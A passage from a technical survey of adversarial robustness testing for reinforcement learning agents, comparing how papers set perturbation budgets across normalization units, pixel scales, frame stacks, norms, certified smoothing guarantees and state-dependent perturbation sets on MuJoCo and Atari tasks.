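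The sharp fall of SA-DQN could be a case of this. Its original recipe ends training at 1/255, and the five budgets in the 2024 comparison are 2.6 to 12.8 times that. If the agents there followed the original recipe, the results show how SA-DQN performs under attacks much larger than those it was trained for, not how well it would perform if trained at 0.05. Both are reasonable to measure. A user who cannot predict the size of future errors cares about the first, while a researcher comparing training methods cares about the second.

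The HalfCheetah agents of Schott and colleagues also coped poorly with much smaller attacks. A smaller budget should never lower an agent's worst-case return if an adversary with a large budget is free to use only part of it. But the attack in their experiments always moves the observation by exactly the chosen length, so the large attacks don't include the small ones. An agent trained only on strongly distorted observations can do worse on nearly clean ones because they are unfamiliar.

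### Reward-preserving attacks

Schott and colleagues proposed replacing the fixed budget in training with one that depends on the situation. Their example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge. The agent can recover from a badly distorted observation in open terrain, but the same distortion on the bridge makes the crossing impossible, and the agent learns nothing from failing. A single budget ε is therefore either too small for open terrain or too large for the bridge.

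Their reward-preserving attack limits the damage instead of the distance. Suppose the agent is in state s and takes action a. Let Q_clean be the highest future return that any policy could earn from there without an attack, and Q_worst the highest it could earn against the strongest attack in the uncertainty set. An attack preserves a share α of the reward if a policy that has adapted to it can still earn at least

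Q_worst + α (Q_clean − Q_worst).

If Q_clean is 3,000, Q_worst is 500 and α is 0.6, the agent must still be able to achieve a return of 2,000 under the attack. Setting α to 0 allows every attack in the set, while setting it to 1 allows only attacks that don't reduce the achievable return.

Nobody can compute these values exactly for a neural network agent, so the training method estimates them as it goes:

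1. A standard gradient attack chooses the direction of the perturbation.
2. A second network predicts the return of a slightly older copy of the agent for 40 possible attack sizes, starting at 0.3 and shrinking by a quarter each time.
3. The method finds the largest size whose predicted return stays above the threshold.
4. It draws the actual size at random, usually below this limit and never above 0.5.

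With a fixed agent, lowering α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended, and the agent's normal performance recovered as α approached 1. In training, values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 gave good results across the test attacks, and 0.6 gave the best.

Agents trained with different values of α also learn different trade-offs between safety and reward. Leaving aside a correction term, an agent facing the strongest allowed attack should switch to a safer action when the gain in worst-case return exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in clean return. The gain must exceed 1.5 times the loss at α = 0.6, but only about 0.43 times the loss at α = 0.3.

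α is easier to compare between papers than ε because it is a share of the return at stake, so it does not depend on the units of the observations. It still needs a perturbation budget, because Q_worst depends on the largest attack in the set. Suppose again that Q_clean is 3,000. If the set allows only small perturbations and Q_worst is 1,500, an attack at α = 0.6 must leave the agent able to earn a return of 2,400. That threshold falls to 1,800 if the set allows larger perturbations and Q_worst is 0. Schott and colleagues chose their limits of 0.3 and 0.5 because agents trained with them performed best, so the choice was as empirical as that of the older budgets.

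The reward-preserving attack would also be a poor common test if papers reported only the return. Suppose two agents have the same clean and worst-case returns, but at α = 0.6 the first stays above the threshold until the perturbation reaches 0.25, and the second only until 0.05. The attack would use larger perturbations against the first agent, and both would end up with about the same return, even though the first withstands perturbations five times as large. Papers would need to report the average perturbation size alongside the return, as the original paper does in its trials with a fixed agent.

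Schott and colleagues avoid this problem in their main comparison by using the adaptive attack only for training. They then test every agent at the same series of fixed perturbation sizes, so the agents can be compared at each size. Another paper could use the same training method without making its results harder to compare, as long as it also tests at fixed budgets.

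## Observation normalization and the units of the budget

A Hopper agent's observations include angles in radians and velocities in meters per second or radians per second, but the perturbation budget ε is a single number without a unit. One number can cover all these observations because the software usually rescales each one before passing it to the policy, a step called observation normalization. The physical size of the error that ε allows depends on how each study rescales the observations.

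### From raw readings to normalized ones

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (2021) describes the usual method, which subtracts a reading's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Each network input then has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. The software can update both statistics as the agent gathers experience. For each reading i, it stores the number of values so far (n), their mean μᵢ and the sum of their squared deviations Mᵢ. When a new value xᵢ arrives, it takes these steps:

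1. Increase n by 1 and compute the distance from the old mean, d = xᵢ − μᵢ.
2. Move the mean by d/n.
3. Add d · (xᵢ − μᵢ) to Mᵢ, using the new mean.
4. Compute the standard deviation, σᵢ = √(Mᵢ/n).
5. Pass x̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ to the network.

After the values 1 and 3, for example, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1. A third value of 5 raises the mean to 3 and the standard deviation to 1.63, so the network receives (5 − 3)/1.63 = 1.22. If the software had stopped updating the mean and standard deviation after the second value, the network would have received (5 − 2)/1 = 3.

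Shifting x̂ᵢ by some amount has the same effect on the network as shifting the raw reading by σᵢ times that amount. A budget of ε in normalized units therefore allows a physical error of up to

ε · σᵢ

in reading i. Suppose an invented robot has a torso angle that changes slowly and a joint velocity that changes fast. The table compares a normalized budget of 0.075 with a budget of 0.075 on the raw readings.

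| Reading | σᵢ | Normalized budget, in physical units | Raw budget, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 0.1 rad | 0.0075 rad (0.4°) | 0.75 |
| Joint velocity | 5 rad/s | 0.375 rad/s | 0.015 |

The raw budget allows ten times as much error in the angle as the normalized budget, but a fifth as much in the velocity. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so a reader cannot tell which test is harder. A raw budget is certain to be at least as hard only if it is at least ε times the largest σᵢ (0.375 here), and certain to be no harder only if it is at most ε times the smallest σᵢ (0.0075 here). The order is unknown between these two values, which differ by a factor of 50.

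The conversion also lets an engineer check whether a published test covers a real sensor. If the sensor's error in reading i is at most eᵢ, the test covers it when eᵢ/σᵢ ≤ ε for every reading. With errors of 0.01 rad and 0.1 rad/s, the ratios are 0.1 and 0.02, so a test at ε = 0.075 does not cover this robot's angle sensor.

### Two agents, two standard deviations

The standard deviations are computed from the states an agent visited, so they can differ between agents that control the same robot. Suppose forward velocity has a standard deviation of 1 m/s for a cautious agent and 3 m/s for a fast one. At ε = 0.075, the adversary can change the velocity reading by up to 0.075 m/s for the cautious agent and 0.225 m/s for the fast one. If both agents keep a return of 2,000, the fast agent has withstood three times as much physical error in that reading.

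This could affect published comparisons, because a defense can change how an agent moves. On Walker2d, Zhang and colleagues report a clean return of 1,870 for an undefended DDPG agent and 4,540 for one of their defended agents. With such different returns, the two agents probably have different gaits. If each was tested with normalization statistics from its own training, the shared budget of 0.05 allowed different physical errors, and we cannot tell from the returns alone which agent had the easier test.

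The statistics can also be out of date for a single agent. *NASDAQ* (2026) criticizes averages over all past observations because the distribution shifts as the agent learns. Suppose a robot's velocity averages 0 during the first half of training and 3 m/s during the second, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s in each half. The pooled variance is 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, so the pooled standard deviation is 1.8 m/s. A budget of 0.1 allows an error of 0.18 m/s, or 18% of the trained agent's standard deviation. *NASDAQ* instead uses moving averages that give recent episodes more weight and leaves out episodes with abnormally low returns.

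A tester can avoid the mismatch between agents by setting the budget with a shared list of reference standard deviations instead of each agent's own σᵢ. The adversary changes each raw reading by at most ε times its reference standard deviation, and each agent then normalizes the result using the statistics from its training.

### Frozen and updating statistics

Software can freeze the normalization statistics after training or keep updating them during the test. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes the statistics from a pretrained PPO agent and freezes them, so the same state always produces the same input. In VecNormalize, the normalization tool in the widely used Stable-Baselines3 library, users have to turn off the updates themselves before a test.

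Updating the normalization statistics matters most if the software computes them from readings the adversary has already altered. *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries* (Havens, Jiang and Sarkar, 2018) studies agents that keep learning through intermittent attacks, typically 5,000 steps with an attack followed by 10,000 without. Some of the attacks add noise with a nonzero mean, which shifts readings in one direction on average.

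Suppose an attack shifts a third of all readings up by b while the normalizer keeps updating. The running mean settles about b/3 too high, so attacked readings look only 2b/3 too high relative to it, and clean readings look b/3 too low. The normalizer has absorbed part of the attack but now distorts clean readings. If every reading were shifted by b, the mean would eventually absorb the whole shift and the attack would stop working. With frozen statistics, the full shift would reach the network every time. A study that leaves the updates on may therefore credit a policy with robustness that comes from the normalizer.

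### What published studies do

ATLA probably uses normalized budgets, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2020, because its code is built on the code for SA-PPO. Zhang, Chen and colleagues state this in the code's documentation, *ATLA robust RL*.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses the statistics supplied with pretrained Stable-Baselines3 agents. It tests four small control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, at budgets from 0 to 0.2. The paper's agent, SortRL, learns by imitating the pretrained PPO agent it is compared with. If both use the PPO agent's statistics, as the description suggests, each ε allows the same physical error for both, and the comparison avoids the problem of the cautious and fast robots.

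SortRL's guarantee can also be converted to physical units. In its network, no action's score can change by more than the largest change in any single input. If the best action's score exceeds the next best by at least 2ε, no perturbation within ε can make the agent prefer another action. With a gap of 0.2, the guarantee holds up to ε = 0.1, which is an error of 5 cm for a position reading normalized by a standard deviation of 0.5 m.

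Other studies appear to use raw units or leave the units unspecified. Havens and colleagues add noise to the state before it reaches the agent, with one bound for all readings. Taken literally, this bound is in raw units, so an error of 0.1 rad counts the same as one of 0.1 rad/s.

Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, defend agents by rounding each reading to one of a few learned values (8 on Walker2d). They follow the experimental setup of Zhang and colleagues, which suggests normalized units, but describe the rounding as acting on the "raw input space". The units matter because rounding removes a perturbation only when the altered reading still rounds to the same value. They also found that using one set of rounding values for all readings lowered clean returns on Walker2d and Reacher, so a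 single scale evidently suited those readings poorly.

### Readings that barely vary

Raw and normalized budgets differ most for readings with a standard deviation near zero. To avoid dividing by zero, software sets a minimum divisor. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* divides by the standard deviation or 0.001, whichever is larger. The next table applies this rule to three invented readings.

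| Standard deviation | Divisor | Normalized budget of 0.1, in physical units | Raw budget of 0.1, in normalized units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 100 |

Under a normalized budget, the adversary can barely change the constant reading, but under a raw budget it can send the network an input of 100 where training always supplied 0. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so weights attached to an input of 0 keep their random starting values unless a separate penalty shrinks them. When these untrained weights are multiplied by 100, their contribution can exceed that of all the useful inputs.

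The formula for the minimum divisor also affects the size of the normalized input. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* adds 10⁻⁸ to the variance before taking the square root, so the smallest divisor is 0.0001. A raw error of 0.1 would then become an input of 1,000, compared with 100 if the smallest divisor were 0.001.

This matters in practice for Ant, where 84 of the 111 readings are contact forces that stay at zero in some versions. *Robust Predictable Control* (2021) attacks an Ant agent with three PGD steps of size 0.1 at each state, but does not give the steps' unit when describing the experiment. If the step size applies to each reading separately, three steps can add up to 0.3. That is twice the conventional Ant budget if the units are normalized, but in raw units it could be negligible for a fast joint and very large for a constant reading.

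Clipping normalized observations can limit how much a perturbation changes the policy's input. *NASDAQ* clips them to a fixed range, and VecNormalize uses −10 to 10 by default. If the adversary acts before the clipping, normalized values of 100 and 1,000 both become 10. A test with a budget in raw units can therefore be much milder with clipping than without it at the same ε.

With a normalized budget, it rarely matters whether the adversary acts before or after clipping. At ε = 0.1, a reading already at 10 can reach 10.1 if the adversary acts after clipping, but cannot exceed 10 if it acts before. Few readings are ten standard deviations from their mean, so this difference should have little effect on the return.

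### Pixel scales and image size

Image observations don't mix units, because every pixel measures brightness. Their main ambiguity is whether the attack comes before or after the software rescales brightness from 0–255 to 0–1. A budget of 0.01 means 2.55 brightness levels if the attack comes after rescaling, as in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, but a hundredth of a level if it comes before.

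Some image networks rescale their inputs again by subtracting an average brightness and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.23. A budget of 8/255, or 0.031 on the scale from 0 to 1, becomes about 0.14 after this step. An attacker who applied 0.031 to the rescaled inputs would use less than a quarter of the intended budget.

The same budget can allow the same maximum change to each pixel of the agent's input whether the attack comes before or after downscaling. Many Atari agents receive a gray image of 84 × 84 pixels made from a color screen of 210 × 160. If each small pixel is a weighted average of screen pixels, with positive weights that add up to 1, shifting every screen pixel by at most ε shifts the small pixel by at most ε. The adversary can reach that maximum by shifting all the screen pixels in a block by ε in the same direction.

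Attacks before and after downscaling are therefore equally strong under the ℓ∞ norm if the blocks do not overlap, apart from rounding and the limits at black and white. In this Atari example the blocks overlap, since 210 is 2.5 times 84. Neighboring small pixels share some screen pixels, so an adversary that acts before downscaling cannot always change the small pixels independently. Its perturbation set is somewhat smaller, which makes an attack after downscaling the harder test. *SA DQN*, the documentation of the code behind the 2020 Atari results, describes the attacks as acting on the network's pixel inputs, and hence after any downscaling.

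### One frame or the whole stack

A single frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so many Atari agents receive the four latest frames together. An adversary may be able to alter all four at every step, or only the newest one.

Each frame appears in four successive observations, so an adversary that can alter the whole stack can perturb the same frame differently each time. If the adversary can alter only the newest frame, each perturbation stays fixed as the frame moves through the stack, and the adversary controls 7,056 numbers per step instead of 28,224.

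The whole-stack adversary can imitate the newest-frame adversary by repeating the perturbations it applied to earlier frames. At the same ε, the worst-case return under whole-stack attacks is therefore never higher than under newest-frame attacks, so readers know the direction of the effect when two papers differ only in this respect. The newest-frame attack is closer to tampering with a camera, while the whole-stack attack requires access to the agent's memory.

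Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) state their convention in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*. They attack world models, which predict how an environment will respond to actions, by perturbing every frame the model receives, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. One model takes five frames of 64 × 64 pixels. Another takes up to three frames of 224 × 224, and three such frames contain about seven times as many pixels as the first model's five. In the planning tests, they recompute the attack each time the agent makes a new plan but do not perturb the goal image.

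One model, Dino WM, also receives the robot's true position, which the image attack does not alter. Rathbun and colleagues suggest that this helps the model withstand attacks meant to make it mistake one state for another. A pixel budget covers only the image, so two agents tested at 8/255 may be left with different amounts of reliable information.

### Normalized or physical units

The main argument for normalized budgets is that one number can cover different kinds of quantities. Nie and colleagues normalize "to eliminate the dimensional influence", so that they can judge an agent's vulnerability to errors in every reading. A normalized budget also does not depend on the choice of unit. Switching position from meters to centimeters shrinks a raw budget of 0.1 from 10 cm to 1 mm, while a normalized budget still allows the same physical error.

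The argument for physical units is that engineers state sensor error in them. A standard deviation measures how much a reading varies as the robot moves, which has little to do with the sensor's accuracy. A more accurate angle sensor would leave the budget ε · σᵢ unchanged, but a gait with larger joint movements would increase it. Equal budgets in standard deviations can also do different amounts of harm, because an agent may depend heavily on one reading and hardly at all on another.

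Normalized budgets are the better choice for comparing training methods in simulation if every agent's budget is computed from the same standard deviations. A claim about a real robot requires a physical limit for each sensor reading. A single unnormalized budget for readings in different units is the hardest to defend, because it neither reflects each sensor's physical limit nor adjusts for scale.

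It may still be possible to convert older results to physical units. A policy trained on normalized readings cannot work properly without its normalization statistics, so a usable copy of the agent has to come with them. Zhang and colleagues released their pretrained agents, so anyone who extracts the standard deviations can multiply them by the published ε to find how much physical error each agent faced.

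## Norms and the shape of the perturbation set

Two papers can use the same ε in the same units and still allow different perturbations, because the norm determines how errors in separate readings combine. The perturbation δ = ŝ − s is a list of d numbers, one for each reading or pixel.

| Norm | What the budget limits | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | the largest single change | max \|δᵢ\| ≤ ε |
| ℓ2 | the overall length of the perturbation | √(Σ δᵢ²) ≤ ε |
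| ℓ1 | the sum of all changes | Σ \|δᵢ\| ≤ ε |
| ℓ0 (sparse) | how many readings change | number of nonzero δᵢ ≤ k |

An ℓ∞ budget suits sensors that each have their own error limit. It lets all of them be wrong by the full amount at once, in the most harmful combination. Under ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets, the readings share one allowance, so a large error in one leaves less for the others. Real sensors rarely share error this way, but the ℓ2 norm fits random noise well, because the probability of Gaussian noise of equal strength in every reading depends only on its ℓ2 norm. An ℓ1 budget favors an attacker who concentrates on the few most influential readings. An ℓ0 budget describes a few sensors that have failed or that an attacker fully controls. It does not limit the size of the changes, so it needs a separate limit on the range of each reading.

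### Converting between norms

If no reading changes by more than ε, then

δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d² ≤ dε²,

so the ℓ2 length is at most ε√d. A perturbation reaches that length when every reading is off by exactly ε, which is where FGSM normally ends up. The sum of the changes can reach εd.

| Observation | d | ε (ℓ∞) | Greatest ℓ2 length, ε√d | Greatest ℓ1 sum, εd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
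| Humanoid | 376 | 0.075 | 1.45 | 28.2 |
| Four 84 × 84 frames | 28,224 | 1/255 | 0.66 | 110.7 |

The same ℓ∞ budget allows a perturbation with almost six times the ℓ2 norm on Humanoid as on Hopper. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.25 on both tasks, an adversary that spread the perturbation evenly could shift each Humanoid reading by only 0.013.

In d dimensions, the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains the ℓ2 ball of radius ε and lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d. If an ℓ2 ball's radius is strictly between ε and ε√d, neither it nor the ℓ∞ ball contains the other. This is the case when the main ℓ2 limit of 0.3 in the HalfCheetah experiments of Schott and colleagues is compared with the conventional ℓ∞ budget of 0.15. Their adversary can shift one of the 17 readings by 0.3, which exceeds the ℓ∞ budget. The ℓ∞ adversary can shift all 17 by 0.15, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.62 and exceeds the ℓ2 limit.

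### Early attacks under several norms

Some of the first attacks on reinforcement learning agents used ℓ2 and ℓ1 as well as ℓ∞. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) ran FGSM under all three norms on four Atari games, against agents trained with three algorithms. They matched the budgets with the conversions above: ε for ℓ∞, ε√d for ℓ2 and εd for ℓ1.

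At the same ε, the ℓ1 attacks lowered the agents' scores the most. Much of this follows from how the budgets were matched across norms. Any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√d has an ℓ1 norm of at most εd, so the ℓ1 set contains the ℓ2 set, which contains the ℓ∞ set. The result shows that a one-step attack can exploit the larger set, but not that ℓ1 attacks are more dangerous when the perturbations are equally visible. With ε = 0.001, the ℓ∞ adversary can change each pixel by a quarter of a brightness level, while the ℓ1 adversary can turn 28 pixels from black to white. In one Pong example, the ℓ1 attack added a fake ball below the real one.

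The norm also affected how much the attacker needed to know about the target. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one agent and applied them to another trained with a different algorithm. This generally weakened the attacks, but in most cases the ℓ1 attacks remained nearly as effective as those computed on the target itself.

In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) limited the ℓ2 norm of perturbations to observations, which were scaled from 0 to 1. Their main attack divides the gradient by its length to get a direction, tries several random distances along it, and keeps the point at which the agent picks the worst action. They retrained a Hopper agent against attacks of size 0.03. This number isn't directly comparable to today's 0.075, because the two limit different quantities in different units.

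A simpler attack in the same paper adds random noise of up to ε/2 in either direction. If the noise is independent for each of the d readings, it fills a box whose corners are ε√d/2 from the true state. This distance is ε for a pole-balancing task with four readings, but would be 1.66ε for Hopper, which has 11. The same noise range can therefore stay within the ℓ2 limit on a small task and exceed it on a larger one.

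From 2020 on, work by Zhang and colleagues, followed by the RADIAL and WocaR-RL defenses, made the ℓ∞ box the standard perturbation set for attacks on observations. It caught on probably in part because a program can keep a perturbation inside the box by clipping each reading separately. Researchers still use it in new areas, as Rathbun and colleagues did in their 2026 attacks on world models.

### Why guarantees use ℓ2

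Much of the research on guarantees, by contrast, uses randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise, the technique behind S-DQN. If the noise is much larger than the adversary's perturbation, the noisy observations look almost the same with and without the attack, so the agent's behavior cannot change much. How much it can change depends on the perturbation's Euclidean length relative to the noise's standard deviation σ, so the natural way to measure the budget is in the ℓ2 norm.

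Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to the total reward of an episode. Their budget B limits the ℓ2 length of all the perturbations in the episode taken together:

√(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … ) ≤ B.

The adversary can save this budget for the moments that matter, such as when the ball in Pong nears the paddle. It can also adapt each perturbation to the noise and actions so far, so the standard proof for image classifiers doesn't apply. Kumar and colleagues first show that an adversary gains nothing by acting at random. They then show that no adaptive adversary can push the probability of a good result below the bound for one that uses all of B on a single number in the first observation, which is easy to calculate.

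*CROP* (2021) also provides ℓ2 guarantees, both for single actions and for total reward. According to *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023), CROP certifies the policy at each step against an adversary that does not adapt. The 2023 paper extends reward guarantees to ℓ1 perturbations and, in a pole-balancing task, to an ℓ0 limit on changes to the agent's actions. Two guarantees with the same ε can therefore differ in the norm, the period the budget covers and whether the adversary can adapt.

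Sun, Gao and Weng use a form of the reward guarantee that can be worked out by hand. The median return under attack is at least the Φ(−B/σ) quantile of the return from unattacked episodes with smoothing noise, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An ℓ2 budget of ε for each of H frames gives B = ε√H. The table uses their Pong settings, H = 2,500 and σ = 0.1, and leaves out their correction for sampling error.

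| ε per frame (ℓ2) | B | B/σ | Share of unattacked episodes below the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.003 | 0.15 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| 0.005 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.00003% |

The last row shows why certified budgets are so small, because the study's 1,000 sampled episodes are too few to measure a one-in-3.5-million return. On RoadRunner, where σ is 0.05, B/σ already reaches 5 at ε = 0.005. The bound of 14,001 that the paper lists there for its smoothed RADIAL agent must therefore lie close to the lowest return in the sample, which is weak support for a guarantee.

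### ℓ2 guarantees beside ℓ∞ attacks

The same paper tests its agents with ℓ∞ attacks, so one Pong agent has results of both types. The attack in this table is PGD adapted to smoothed agents.

| Smoothed RADIAL agent on Pong | Norm | ε | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | ℓ2 | 0.001 | 20.0 |
| Guaranteed | ℓ2 | 0.005 | 18.0 |
| Measured under attack | ℓ∞ | 0.01 | 21.0 |
| Measured under attack | ℓ∞ | 0.05 | 20.8 |

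The agent would appear to play better as the attacks grow if the table's budgets were read as a single column. This is partly because the guarantees are lower bounds and the attacked scores are upper bounds, and partly because the budgets use different norms. An ℓ2 budget of 0.005 per frame is just enough to change one pixel by one brightness level. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 on a single 84 × 84 frame allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.84, which is 168 times as large.

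Readers can convert these results, but only in the direction that keeps each one true:

- A guarantee for ℓ2 radius R also holds for ℓ∞ radius R/√d. On one Atari frame, 0.005 becomes 0.00006, or 0.015 brightness levels.
- A return measured under an ℓ∞ attack of size ε is also an upper bound on the worst-case return for ℓ2 radius ε√d.

After conversion, the guarantee covers changes of at most 0.015 levels to every pixel, while the attacks start at 2.55 levels. This agent's worst-case score has no informative lower bound for changes between those sizes.

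The adversary also need not split the budget evenly over frames. For B = 0.25, the guarantee covers an adversary that changes about 4,000 of the 7,056 pixels by one level in a single frame and leaves all other frames unchanged. A per-step budget does not let an adversary shift budget from one frame to another.

Guarantees for single actions need the same care. Sun, Gao and Weng report that no perturbation shorter than 0.104 on Pong or 0.113 on Freeway can change their best agent's action in a typical frame. With the 100 noise samples they use, their formula cannot give a radius above 0.116, however robust the agent is. With 10,000 samples, as in *CROP*, the ceiling would be 0.225. *CROP*'s own formula depends on the range of values that the agent's network can output. In an example from the 2024 paper, narrowing the assumed range from ±10 to ±3.5 raises the radius from 0.007 to 0.086. *CROP*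 estimates the range from sampled episodes, so it may certify too large a radius if the true range is wider.

Proving that one agent outperforms another under attack requires a lower bound on the better agent's reward, which a guarantee can provide within a single norm. On Pong and a pole-balancing task, Kumar and colleagues found that the guaranteed average reward of their smoothed agents exceeded what undefended agents earned under an actual attack. If the attack stayed within the certified budget, this proves that the smoothed agents rank higher. However, the guarantee applies to the agent with noise added, and the noise can ruin its play. When Sun, Gao and Weng added smoothing to an ordinary Pong agent without retraining it, its score fell from 21 to −20.8 before any attack, so its guaranteed score of −21 is uninformative.

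### Hopper with one wrong reading

All four norms treat every reading alike, and so does a budget that is the same in every state. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) tested this assumption on a Hopper agent trained with PPO. They added a constant error to only one of its 11 readings at every step and averaged the return over 20 episodes. Without any error, the return was 3547.9.

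| Altered reading | Error 0.1 | Error 0.2 | Error 0.3 | Error 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torso angle | 3580.5 | 3575.7 | 3468.9 | 3583.8 |
| Leg joint angle | 3497.9 | 3540.5 | 3153.6 | 3098.3 |
| Foot joint velocity | 3580.4 | 2966.1 | 2523.7 | 1744.4 |
| Height | 3282.5 | 2169.2 | 1501.0 | 1093.8 |
| Vertical velocity | 3435.4 | 3035.1 | 1967.7 | 994.7 |
| Torso angular velocity | 3475.6 | 3395.5 | 1627.0 | 414.6 |

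An error of 0.4 in the torso angle has no visible effect, while the same error in the torso's angular velocity reduces the agent's return by 88%. The agent is most sensitive to errors in height when the errors are 0.3 or smaller, and to errors in angular velocity when they are 0.4. The errors are probably in standard deviations, because the code builds on the software for SA-PPO and ATLA.

The experiment covers one training method, only upward errors, and no combinations of readings. It still shows that a uniform budget tests some readings severely and others hardly at all.

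### A perturbation set built from a tolerated loss

Chen, Liu and Katz replace the uniform box with one that has a separate width for each reading and changes from state to state. In state s, the adversary may change reading i by at most rᵢ(s). They ask for the largest such box that keeps the loss of discounted return within a tolerance β:

maximize the average of r₁(s) + … + r_d(s), subject to J(π) − J(π, ν) ≤ β for every adversary ν in the set.

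The constraint is hard to check because an attacked agent reaches states it would not otherwise visit, and which ones depends on the attack. Their method avoids this problem with a surrogate constraint:

1. Run the agent without an attack and record the states it visits.
2. In each state, estimate how much worse the attacked action would be than the agent's average action. This requires an extra network, which they train alongside the policy.
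3. Add a penalty, α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the attacked and normal action probabilities. It stands in for the harm done by reaching unfamiliar states.
4. Require the average of this sum to be at most (1 − γ)β.

After approximating the sum with a quadratic function, they obtain a formula for the widths:

rᵢ(s) = (κ − |gᵢ(s)|) / Mᵢ(s).

Here gᵢ(s) measures how quickly a small error in reading i makes the agent's action worse, and Mᵢ(s) is an upper estimate of how sharply the harm and the penalty grow with larger errors. κ is the same for all states and rises with β. Sensitive readings therefore get narrower limits than harmless ones. The formula holds only while every width stays between zero and a maximum, which the experiments set at 2.5.

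The paper also proves a limit on how far the true loss can exceed β, but with γ = 0.99 the limit is about 490,000 times the square of the largest one-step advantage, divided by α. The experiments use tolerances between 5 and 40, so the evidence that the method works has to come from the tests.

### How well the tolerance held

The tests covered four types of agent on three MuJoCo tasks, with four training runs each. The adversaries were random noise, the critic attack, MAD and PA-AD, all adapted to the new boxes. The table gives the largest loss of discounted return that any of them caused. Without an adversary, discounted returns ranged from about 256 to 422.

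| Task and perturbation set | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ℓ∞ with ε = 0.15 | 321.2 | 9.7 | 171.9 | 30.5 |
| HalfCheetah, β = 40 | 34.2 | 22.4 | 26.1 | 44.4 |
| Hopper, ℓ∞ with ε = 0.15 | 168.9 | 0.6 | 103.0 | 25.7 |
| Hopper, β = 40 | 21.0 | 30.8 | 127.7 | 21.7 |
| Walker2d, ℓ∞ with ε = 0.15 | 162.3 | 50.3 | 165.1 | 135.2 |
| Walker2d, β = 40 | 105.6 | 128.3 | 12.3 | 50.0 |

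The method works as intended on HalfCheetah, where losses range from 10 to 321 at a fixed ε but only from 22 to 44 at β = 40. Over all tasks, agents and tolerances, the loss stayed within β in 37 of 48 cases and within 1.25β in 41. Some failures were large, such as the losses of about 128 for ATLA-PPO on Hopper and SA-PPO on Walker2d, more than three times the tolerance. At β = 40, the loss exceeded the tolerance for five of the 12 agents.

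These figures depend heavily on α, which Chen, Liu and Katz set separately for each task and type of agent, at values from 0.0075 to 0.25. For WocaR-PPO on Hopper at β = 40, raising α from 0.15 to 0.2 cut the loss from 189.0 to 21.7. For ATLA-PPO, their chosen value of 0.0075 gave the loss of 127.7, while 0.02 would have given 17.7. When α is too low, many widths reach the maximum of 2.5 and the formula no longer applies. With no penalty, 36% of the widths for the PPO Hopper agent reached the maximum.

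Discounted return also understates the damage from late failures. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps into an episode counts for less than 1% of an immediate one, so an agent that falls late loses little discounted return. At β = 40, PA-AD lowered the SA-PPO Hopper agent's discounted return by 12% but its undiscounted episode return by 63%, from 3203 to 1198. A tolerance set in discounted return can therefore allow a much larger loss of episode return than it appears to.

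### Size at a fixed loss

This method fixes the tolerated loss and compares the perturbation sizes that keep each agent within it, whereas the usual table compares returns at a fixed perturbation size. Wider limits therefore indicate a more robust agent. On Hopper, SA-PPO had wider limits than the other agents for nearly every reading. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues also limit damage instead of distance, but they set one perturbation length for the whole observation and are used mainly for training.

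Existing ℓ∞ results allow a rough version of the same reversal. Suppose a user can accept a loss of 40 discounted points on HalfCheetah. Undefended PPO loses more than that at all four budgets in the paper's ℓ∞ tests (0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20). ATLA-PPO stays within the limit up to 0.05, WocaR-PPO up to 0.15 and SA-PPO up to 0.20. This ranking requires no α, but it still assumes all readings are equally uncertain.

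For now, the new method is more convincing for diagnosing one agent than for comparing several. Its widths show which sensors an agent depends on, which no single budget can do. They are harder to use for ranking agents, because one agent may have wider limits for angles and another for velocities. The comparison also fails if the agents' actual losses in return differ. On Walker2d at β = 40, SA-PPO lost ten times as much return as ATLA-PPO, so wider limits for SA-PPO would not show that it is more robust.

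### Changes to what an image shows

For images, distance in pixel values is also a poor measure of how much a perturbation changes the meaning of a frame. Suppose the ball in a simplified Pong frame covers four pixels and is brighter than the background by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving the ball elsewhere changes eight pixels, which gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.70. Making the whole 84 × 84 frame brighter by 6/255 gives a distance of 1.98, though a person would barely notice. Any ℓ2 budget that allows the brightening therefore also allows the moved ball. An ℓ∞ budget between 0.024 and 0.6 would allow only the brightening, but a budget of 0.6, which is needed to allow the moved ball, would also allow almost any other picture.

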